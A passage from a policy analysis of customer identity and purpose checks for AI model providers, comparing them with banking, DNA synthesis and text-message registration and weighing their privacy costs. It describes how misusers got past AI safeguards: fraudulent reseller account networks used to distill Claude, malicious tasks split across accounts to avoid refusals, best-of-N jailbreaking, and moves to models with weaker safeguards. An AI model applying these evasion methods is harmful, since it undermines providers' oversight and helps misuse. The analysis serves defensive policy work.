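The best-documented case for linking accounts concerns distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

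| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censored versions of political questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
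| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence.

The laboratories bought access from commercial resellers that ran large networks of accounts on Anthropic's interface and on cloud platforms. One network operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

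The campaign's 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. The furniture shop's chatbot sends more than three times as many requests in a day. Some accounts must have been far busier than average, but volume alone would not have exposed most of the accounts.

The individual prompts looked harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which a consultancy could routinely send. Anthropic could see the pattern only by looking across accounts, when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Any one of those accounts would have passed a purpose check if it had declared "data analysis" as its purpose.

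Anthropic does not say when the campaigns began or how long it took to detect them. It gives some indication of timing only for MiniMax, whose campaign it caught before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Although Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running, the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total across all the campaigns.

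Anthropic built classifiers to detect the prompts that distillers use and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. It began sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Applicants on these routes have to claim to be a particular kind of customer, such as a university or a young company, so the closest this case came to a false stated purpose was a false claim about the kind of customer.

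Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic has not published the metadata behind its attributions. In the same announcement, Anthropic also argues for export controls that would hurt the three laboratories. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

### What happened after February

The campaigns continued. In the largest that Anthropic has measured, operators affiliated with Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, according to the company's September report. That was about nine times the February total for three laboratories. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

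At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account, or about a third of the furniture shop's normal traffic. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, which had used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

The increase shows that Anthropic's February changes were not enough to stop a large company, but it does not prove that they failed, because Anthropic may have found more by looking harder. Anthropic now blocks requests that it confidently associates with distillation and tries to trace accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. If it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. It has not said how many accounts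 received a demand or how many passed.

Both disclosures support identity checks in one respect, because a scheme that needs thousands of accounts depends on accounts being easy to open. If each account had required a different living person with a passport, as OpenAI's identity check does, the February campaigns would have needed 24,000 people. Paying them $50 each would have cost $1.2 million, which would hardly deter a big company, but recruiting that many people without attracting attention would be difficult. With only 500 verified accounts, the laboratories would have had to put 32,000 exchanges through each one, which would have made the accounts much easier to spot.

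But Anthropic identified the laboratories from traffic, payments and metadata, not documents, and it could collect that data without asking honest customers for anything more. Stricter checks at its own sign-up page also would not stop misuse through accounts on cloud platforms or keys stolen from verified customers. The case is therefore much stronger evidence for identity matching than for collecting passports. It is also weak evidence about small-scale crime, because the parcel gang might need only a handful of accounts and could pay people to open them.

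### Resold access and divided work

Okta, which sells log-in and identity software, found more than half a dozen services advertising cut-price access to AI models in 2026. Sellers offer discounts of 70% to 90%, often by exploiting free credits for new customers. One service had 881 registered users, and another had fewer than 1,000. Okta has an interest in the problem because it sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, but both services had accidentally made their user numbers public. Okta believes that Chinese-language services operate on a much larger scale.

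In the biology case with the shared logins, the resold account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them drafted a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, evade the immune system. A random sample of the account's conversations could easily have missed it.

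Stolen keys can also stay in use for weeks. One criminal in Anthropic's report used a victim's key for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A purpose record could help here. If a thief used a furniture shop's key to break into networks, the requests would not match the shop's recorded purpose, and the provider might notice the theft before the shop did.

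Offenders can also divide a task so that no single request or session reveals it. An Iranian developer of spying software worked through 16 separate organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work came in small pieces. A provider may be able to reconstruct the task from linked accounts, but not if some of the pieces go to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio used one provider's model for conversation, another's for short replies and a third for pictures.

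Banned operators can also return quickly. After Anthropic removed the chikungunya platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

### Moving to another model

People a provider turns away can use a different model. After Claude refused some requests from the chikungunya platform's users, the platform sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

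Anyone can download an openly released model and run it privately, so there is no account to verify and no provider to sample the requests. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work on Claude but did not affect the finished system, which runs on a model installed on local computers. OpenAI had earlier reported that a Chinese influence programme emphasised locally run Chinese models.

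Open models limit what KYC checks can achieve but don't make them pointless. The two groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why. Others paid resellers, hid their locations and opened new accounts after bans, which suggests that the open alternatives were not good enough for them. Sending an offender to a weaker model can also reduce the harm. Anthropic's classifiers restricted a researcher working on bird flu to the company's weakest models for several weeks, and Anthropic estimates that those models gave much less help than its best ones would have. The benefit of displacing people therefore depends on how far the next-best model lags behind, which can change within months.

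### What experts expected

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that providers of large models could take. They drew the measures from the literature and narrowed the list with the help of a workshop in June 2024. The experts rated how effectively each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures.

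KYC screening was one of the 27 measures, and at least 91% of the experts considered every measure feasible. However, it was not among the eight that Uuk and colleagues chose as priorities. Those eight included outside audits before release, with agreement of 62% to 87% across the four risks, and reporting of safety incidents, with 70% to 91%. The priority closest to KYC was filtering inputs and outputs, with 51% to 84%.

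This result is weaker evidence against KYC than it seems. To become a priority, a measure had to do well across all four risks, and checking customers' identities seems unlikely to make a model less biased. Support may also have been split between KYC and a ban on high-stakes applications, a separate item on the list that also required KYC procedures. Finally, Uuk and colleagues defined KYC as screening before a provider grants access to models with very high misuse potential, or to users who produce large amounts of output. This definition excludes later checks of whether users' requests match their stated purpose.

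The survey measures expert opinion and does not report cases in which screening stopped anyone. The experts rated the measures on the assumption that the law would require them, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. Real checks have so far been narrower and less consistent than the experts assumed. Only 7.9% of the sample, about six people, came from industry, where someone might have known what the checks were catching.

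### The missing trial

Nobody has published a comparison between customers who went through these checks and similar customers who did not. A provider could run one by randomly choosing which new business customers must verify their identity and complete a purpose record, then monitoring both groups in the same way for six months. Reviewers who decide whether an account has broken the rules should not know which group it is in.

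The trial would need to be large because misuse is rare. Suppose one unchecked account in 200 is abusive and the checks halve that rate. With 10,000 accounts in each group, the provider would expect 50 abusive accounts in one and 25 in the other, a difference of nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 in each, it would expect five and two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a large trial would miss abuse that the monitoring does not detect. The provider would also need to record how many people abandoned the form, since some would be honest customers and others would be abusers who went elsewhere.

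A trial would be awkward for models so dangerous that nobody would want to leave a group of users unchecked. For those models, a provider could instead compare abuse before and after it introduced a check. OpenAI could have done this when it began verifying organisations in April 2025, although offenders who moved to its older models would have made the check look more effective than it was.

Even without a trial, providers could publish much more about the checks they already run. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found that they rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Threat reports have since become longer, but they still cover only selected cases. Anthropic publishes enforcement and complaint figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of its consumer service, Claude.ai. A similar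 table for business customers could show how many accounts had to prove their identity, how many passed, and how many of those the company later banned. For each ban, the provider could record the first signal of misuse and the number of days between the first violation and the ban. If it began comparing customers' requests with their stated purposes, it could also report how many accounts did not match and how many of those had an innocent explanation.

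## What does experience in banking and other screened trades suggest?

No AI provider has published a trial of these checks, but banks have long asked customers what an account is for and compared their transactions with the answer. Auditors, lobbyists and academics have tried to measure the results. Firms that make DNA to order and companies that carry business text messages also screen their customers.

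### How a bank checks an account against its purpose

The banking rule closest to the AI proposal is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standard described earlier, under which a bank must understand the purpose of a relationship and check that transactions stay consistent with it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for examiners of US banks, sets out how this works in practice. (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the American law against money laundering.)

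When a business opens an account, the bank works out a risk profile. It may ask a riskier business for financial statements, its main customers and suppliers, where it trades and how much money it expects to move. The bank then compares the account's activity with what it was told to expect. If a furniture shop had told its bank to expect card payments and then began depositing $60,000 in cash every week, the bank's software would raise an alert. An analyst would look for an explanation, and if the analyst found none, the bank would report the shop to the authorities.

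The manual also describes activity that doesn't fit a customer's profile as a common sign that the customer's circumstances have changed. The bank should then update its records and reconsider the risk. This is also a sensible first response for an AI provider when a furniture shop starts using its customer-support account to write product descriptions.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, has said that its rule does not categorically require banks to collect information about expected activity from all customers. However, according to the notes to the FATF standard that CFATF publishes, a customer who is low-risk for identity checks is not automatically low-risk for monitoring. A model provider could reasonably ask a well-known university for fewer documents, but it would still have reason to monitor the university's use, because somebody could steal its API key.

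Banks also face stricter rules on intermediaries than model providers do. FATF (2012) requires the sender's details to stay with a wire transfer throughout the payment chain. If a bank provides an account that another bank's customers can use directly, it must be satisfied that the other bank has checked those customers and will supply information about them on request. An AI gateway, by contrast, can often leave the end-user field empty in its requests to the model provider.

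### How much criminal money the checks stop

The lowest estimate comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concludes that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol writes that authorities intercept about $3 billion each year, compared with an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds and more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

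European estimates are higher. Europol, the EU's police agency, calculated that authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1%, according to Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. The confiscation rate was still below 2% when EU justice ministers met in January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

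All these percentages depend on a guess about how much criminals earn. A report quoted in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* put the annual profits of nine criminal markets at between €92 billion and €188 billion, so seizures of about €4 billion could be anywhere from 2.2% to 4.4% of the total. The estimates also leave out crimes that never happened because the criminal could not get an account, and they count seizures that banks did not help bring about. They show that most criminal money gets through, but not how much more would get through without the checks.

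The same problem would affect any claim about AI. A provider can count the accounts it closes, but it can't count the people who never applied because they expected questions.

### Alerts and reports

The best-known figures on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, law enforcement would have followed up on about one alert in 625.

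The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports were, because the group wants lighter rules and police can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. But the group's count of alerts is consistent with other evidence. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false.

High rates of false alarms can be avoided. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. With the existing rules, 61% of 211 alerts a month were correct. With a new model, 89% of 302 were correct, so analysts got about 269 good alerts instead of 129, and fewer false ones. The trial lasted only a month and involved three analysts, but it suggests that looking for one well-defined kind of misuse helps. For a model provider,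 "a support bot that has gained a tool for sending text messages" is probably a better alert than "unusual activity".

Filing more suspicious transaction reports has not clearly produced more money-laundering convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, compared the number of reports in EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions one to five years later. Countries with more reports had more convictions, and convictions also tended to rise within a country as its reports did. But when the researchers allowed for trends common to all the countries, the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They used national figures, and countries define a report differently. They also did not test whether reports prevent crime.

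Jensen and colleagues also discuss a possible reason, which economists call "crying wolf". If a bank risks a large fine for missing a suspicious customer but faces no penalty for a useless report, it will report anyone doubtful, and the useful reports get lost among the rest. Bank staff told the researchers they call reports made to avoid fines "defensive reports". In August 2026, for example, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Model providers don't have this incentive as long as they decide for themselves what to report, but a law that fined them for every missed offender could create it.

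Investigators do use the reports. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Over two years, more than 87% of the cases that criminal investigators at the US tax authority recommended for prosecution had a related filing. But with 25 million filings a year, many people who handle a lot of cash will have one, and the 87% figure doesn't show whether the filing started the case.

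Surveys of the police are no better as evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found that FinCEN's surveys had response rates of 2% to 10%. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised FinCEN for presenting "Effectiveness +90%" as a success when the figure was the share of surveyed officials who said they valued the data. A model provider that published only the number of accounts it had flagged would make a similar mistake.

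### What compliance costs, and who loses an account

The 19 banks in the lobby group's survey spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on compliance with the anti-money-laundering rules. That is about $3,750 for each suspicious activity report, although the money also paid for identity checks and millions of cash reports. For the whole financial sector, Mayer Brown (2025) cites a 2024 survey that put the cost above $60 billion a year. Banks supply most of these numbers and would benefit if regulators believed them. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the lobby group's figure of 21.41 hours per report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98.

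GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act* estimated that complying with the act cost 11 banks between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018, with proportionally higher costs for smaller banks. Compliance costs ranged from 0.4% of operating expenses at a large community bank to 2.4% at a small one, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*.

These costs give banks a reason to drop honest customers. Suppose an account earns the bank $300 a year and an analyst costs $50 an hour. A report that takes 21.41 hours then costs about $1,070, or three and a half years of profit from the account, even if the customer is innocent. Refusing the whole category of customers that tends to set off alerts may be cheaper. Banks call this de-risking. In 2013, Barclays decided to stop serving many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad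 used to send money home. Dahabshiil had to go to court to delay the closure.

Many honest customers could be at risk, judging by the banks' risk labels. The 19 banks labeled about 2.36 million customers "high risk". At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report in 2017, and 0.3% were the subject of a law enforcement inquiry. Some of the other 94% may have been criminals whom nobody noticed, but most were probably ordinary people and firms with an unusual business or address.

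Regulators do not ask for these closures. FDIC (2024), a statement from a US bank regulator, says banks need not apply extra checks to any particular type of customer, and FATF tells countries not to disrupt legitimate charities unduly. But a bank can call an account closure a commercial decision, and neither statement changes the calculation above. Banks told GAO that they had restricted higher-risk products and services to control risk and cost.

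Much the same problem arises with AI. A freelance penetration tester who spends $20 a month on requests and triggers a review every few weeks costs the provider more than he pays. The provider would save money by refusing all freelance testers, with little effect on large consultancies. A tester who loses one model can use another, whereas a firm can hardly operate without a bank account. But if every provider makes the same calculation, the others will refuse him too. A provider can reduce the temptation to refuse whole groups by making reviews cheaper and by recording how many of the accounts it closed had broken a rule.

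### Splitting payments to stay under a limit

American banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. Someone with $45,000 to hide can deposit $9,000 a day for five days, and no single day's deposit will trigger a report. This is called structuring, which FinCEN (2025) defines as arranging cash transactions, in any amount and at one or more institutions, to evade the reporting requirement.

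Banks have to add up a customer's cash transactions over the day, so ten deposits of $2,000 count as $20,000. They also have to look for and report patterns that seem designed to avoid the reporting limit. Splitting up transactions to avoid the limit, known as structuring, is illegal even if the money is clean. In some areas near the Mexican border, FinCEN has lowered the limit for money-transfer and similar businesses to $1,000, according to Morrison Foerster.

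Looking for patterns near the limit produces many false alarms, because a restaurant may honestly take $9,000 in cash every weekend. In the lobby group's survey, 18% of alerts concerned structuring at banks that recorded the alert type, but only 3,545 of the resulting reports led to follow-up inquiries. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that amounts near $10,000 are not enough to require a report unless the bank has reason to suspect evasion. Davis Polk quotes US Treasury Under Secretary Hurley calling mass reporting of businesses that banks know to be legitimate "a foolish waste of time".

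Raising the reporting thresholds would cut paperwork but lose useful information. Doubling them would have reduced cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to GAO. But the median cash report that criminal investigators at the IRS, the tax authority, used in their cases was for about $12,000 to $12,500, so banks would not have filed most of those reports under a $20,000 threshold.

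AI customers can split their work too, across accounts, sessions or companies. A thief can also find the volume limit in the purpose record. If the furniture shop declares up to 7,200 requests a day and normally sends 2,400, someone with a stolen key can add 4,500 without exceeding the declared volume. Random sampling avoids this weakness because it has no volume limit to stay under. In this example, 65% of the traffic would be off-purpose, and a sample of 200 conversations would show it immediately.

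A bank can add up a customer's cash deposits more easily than an AI provider can judge what a customer's requests amount to. Five deposits of $9,000 make $45,000, but five harmless chemistry questions may or may not make a dangerous plan. A provider could ban splitting work to avoid its checks, as the law bans structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. But developers routinely divide jobs into small requests because the software works better that way, so the provider would have to prove that a customer did so to evade the checks.

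### Reporting to the state, and the time it takes

Each country's financial intelligence unit receives reports from all of that country's banks. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of five banks may look ordinary to each, but the unit can combine their reports if the banks file them. Banks must keep records for at least five years so that investigators can reconstruct transactions. FATF also requires the law to protect staff who report in good faith, even if the customer turns out to have done nothing wrong.

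Model providers share some warnings with one another and with the authorities, but only voluntarily. An offender who plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's is like the person with accounts at five banks, because no single company sees all of the activity. Banks report to a financial intelligence unit, but no equivalent body collects reports from every model provider. Such a body would need excerpts from customers' conversations to judge the reports, and those excerpts would reveal far more than a list of deposits.

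Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them, which makes it harder to ask questions. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that a bank may still ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as it doesn't reveal the report. A model provider has more freedom to ask such questions.

Speed matters more with AI than in banking. An American bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious facts, and up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. The authorities may still be able to freeze the money then, because it must be held somewhere. The customer who used Claude to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses took about an hour, and nobody can take the text back. Checks at a bank's pace therefore suit only frauds that continue for weeks.

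Lying to a bank can be a crime, so a dishonest customer may risk prosecution as well as losing the account. A customer who lies to a model provider mainly risks losing access and being sued for breach of contract.

American regulators are also moving away from treating every customer alike. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks direct more of their attention to higher-risk customers and acknowledged that banks cannot detect every suspicious transaction (National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). By September, it was preparing to rewrite the due-diligence rule (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). An AI provider that demanded a full purpose record from every customer would be adopting an approach that banking regulators are giving up.

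### DNA made to order

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that build it from a sequence sent as text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes this step as a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. At many companies, software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA.

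Tests of this screening have gone badly. In 2006, a Guardian journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in London. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work. They used simple tricks to disguise the fragments, and 36 of the companies shipped them. The fragments were legal to sell and the organisation worked on biosecurity, so some companies might have refused a more suspicious customer. But a company that had seriously compared the order with the customer's work should at least have asked a question.

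AI makes it easier to disguise an order for synthetic DNA, because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Chan and colleagues consider this a concrete weakness of screening by similarity. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

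DNA companies have an easier job than model providers in most respects. They receive far fewer orders, a program can compare each ordered sequence with a list, and a laboratory can wait a few days while someone makes checks by phone. Models receive huge numbers of requests from software and must answer within seconds, which *Beyond Training* describes as a difficulty for any customer checks on API traffic. If 36 of 38 companies failed under the easier conditions, model providers that check customers only on paper seem unlikely to do well.

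Questioning customers only after a suspicious order is a practice that carries over to AI, and Anthropic's form for blocked cybersecurity work already follows it. Hiring outsiders to place suspicious orders carries over too. A provider could give a testing firm ten accounts with false stated purposes and count how many the provider's checks catch. This would cost much less than a randomised trial and could start within weeks, but it would test only for the tricks the testers thought of.

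### Registered text messages

American mobile carriers run the scheme most like the one proposed for AI. A business that sends texts by software from an ordinary ten-digit number has to register with The Campaign Registry, which keeps the records for the carriers. The business gives its legal name and tax number, declares a use for each "campaign", such as delivery notices or marketing, supplies sample messages, and explains how the recipients agreed to be contacted. The carriers use the registration to decide how many messages the business may send, and by 2025 the largest carriers were blocking unregistered traffic from these numbers. T-Mobile also charges fines for phishing and for evading the scheme, which messaging companies pass on to the sender.

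Text scams continued. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $470 million in reported losses to scams that began with a text message in 2024, about five times the figure for 2020, and fake parcel notices were among the most common. The total covers all texts, including many that never pass through the registered route, so it doesn't prove that registration failed. Criminals can send messages through Apple's iMessage, from foreign numbers or from racks of ordinary SIM cards. The parcel gang would probably do the same, and registration may have reduced fraud on the registered route without reducing it overall.

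Small senders bore much of the inconvenience. A sole trader without a tax number could register only on a restricted tier with low sending limits. The fees were modest, but clubs, churches and one-person firms complained of long waits and unexplained rejections. A large retailer can pay a specialist to get the wording of a campaign right. AI purpose records would probably also be more of a burden for small users than for large ones.

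Text messaging resembles AI in ways that banking and DNA synthesis do not. The messages are free text, software sends them in very large numbers, and the sender declares a purpose in advance. Sample messages would also be easy to add to an AI purpose record, since a program could compare five example requests with the account's real traffic. However, carriers get help from recipients that model providers do not. Anyone who receives a scam text can forward it to 7726, a free number for reporting spam, and the carrier can look up who sent it. Someone who receives a fake redelivery notice written by a model usually does not know that a model wrote it, and could not tell which company's model it was.

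## What do the checks cost in privacy?

KYC checks give a provider identity documents and face scans from the employee who verifies the organisation, records of what the firm plans to do, and samples of what people typed. The samples come mostly from end users, who have never dealt with the provider and may not know which company's model is answering them.

At the furniture shop, one manager would show a passport once, while the shop's chatbot handles about 12,000 conversations a month. A leaked passport scan would hurt the manager more than a leaked question about a sofa would hurt a shopper. But some shoppers write more than they need to, and nobody asked them whether an AI company could keep what they wrote.

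### Passports and selfies

An employee who verifies an employer's account with a face scan takes a personal risk for the firm's benefit, since they can't replace a stolen scan as they could a password. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a face scan used to confirm someone's identity counts as biometric data, and the company will usually need that person's explicit consent. Consent has to be voluntary, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse an employer freely. The safest choice is a director who volunteers, since directors are already answerable for the account.

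Much of the reaction to Anthropic's ID checks in 2026 concerned how little the company had explained. Forrester commented on this in April, and Russian passport holders whose accounts Anthropic had suspended complained about it in October.

One of Anthropic's main assurances is that the verification company Persona holds the images. This protects users if someone breaks into Anthropic but makes Persona a more attractive target. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked an outside support company might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

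The second assurance is that Anthropic will use the data only for verification and for its legal and safety obligations. The more broadly Anthropic interprets "safety", the less this protects users. A passport also shows nationality as well as a name. If nationality was the reason for the October suspensions, the suspended users gave Anthropic the grounds to remove them when they complied with its request.

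### What a purpose record gives away

The furniture shop reveals little by declaring its languages and its January sale, but a biotechnology start-up that applies for special access may have to describe unpublished research. A penetration tester who lists the networks their clients have allowed them to attack gives the provider a list criminals would want. A software firm may be describing its next product to a company that could build the same thing, which is a problem for competition.

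The GDPR protects people, so it covers the names in these records but not a company's plans. The customer has to rely on its contract and trade secret law to protect those. But a precise record reduces the loss of privacy for end users, because the provider can compare the declared volume and tools with the traffic without opening any conversations.

### How long providers keep requests

The providers' current terms differ in how long they keep requests, what they keep, and who can avoid it.

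| Service | What the provider stores by default | For how long | Who can avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Prompts, once a classifier has found suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Some projects, if the model's developer agrees |
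| Google's Gemini Developer API | All prompts, added context and answers | 55 days | Projects that Google approves |
| Anthropic's most capable models | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Eligible firms, for internal uses and for a limited time |

OpenAI offers two options that keep customers' content out of its abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets customers use features that store content, such as saved conversations. Zero data retention also switches off some of that storage. Under either option, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review. Customers who choose either option become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

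The retention period for the Gemini Developer API comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and the Google Cloud periods come from a separate page that Google revises often. On that page, Google has raised the period for flagged prompts from 30 days to 90 and cut the period for other companies' powerful models from 60 days to 30. A shop that copies these periods into its own privacy notice will have to keep checking them.

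Large customers get more privacy on Google Cloud. By default, Google exempts customers with a master agreement from prompt logging and human review on most of its own models, while customers who accepted the online terms are subject to both. A patient of a large hospital group may therefore have more protection than a patient of a village practice that uses the same model, though neither patient chose the contract. Google has some reason for the difference, because it knows the customers it negotiates with and a criminal gang is unlikely to negotiate a master agreement.

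According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule applies to its Mythos and Fable models on every platform where it offers them, and customers' existing terms apply to its other models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

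Customers who use these models through a cloud platform may have to consider two companies' access to their data. Anthropic says Google customers' data stays in Google's cloud, but Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let Google share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both can be true if Anthropic's software examines the data within Google's cloud. A firm that has to tell its clients who can access their data would still need to name both companies.

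### Zero data retention

Some customers cannot accept any of this storage. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, acknowledges that customers may conclude they have no right to let Microsoft store their prompts or let its staff read them. A law firm, for example, cannot waive its clients' confidentiality without their consent.

Under zero data retention, a provider can still screen each request as it arrives. The main loss is the ability to compare requests. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Each variation looks like an isolated failure unless the provider has kept the others. The purpose check is difficult for the same reason, since it depends on all of an account's requests taken together.

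OpenAI can block these customers' suspicious requests individually. It can also limit their access for repeated suspicious activity in cybersecurity, because it discards the text of their requests but keeps the account and a count of such activity. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, Google clears network addresses and account IDs from its logs as well as the text, which leaves it less information for matching accounts.

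Both companies decide which customers may have zero data retention, so the approval is a KYC check. Because a provider can monitor these customers less than others, it has to know more about them beforehand.

In June 2026, Anthropic imposed a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. The rule overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. About two weeks later, after pressure from large customers, Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible firms zero retention until it was ready. Anthropic's large customers got a change in under three months, while small customers got less. The interim offer covers only a firm's internal applications, so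 public chatbots apparently don't qualify, although their users have the least say over how their data is kept.

In both schemes, the logs can stay on storage the customer controls while the provider's software searches them for patterns, but the schemes differ in who learns the result.

- In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account.
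- In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic's employees do not have to read anything.

Sending the alert to the customer works well if the customer is a victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know at once and can investigate better than the provider. But if the customer is the offender, the alert tells them that their misuse has been detected. OpenAI's version is more useful against a dishonest customer because OpenAI at least learns that something is wrong. Anthropic reduces the problem by offering its scheme, which was designed with large banks and other regulated companies, to established firms.

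Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. Unlike a bank, a furniture shop has no staff for that work.

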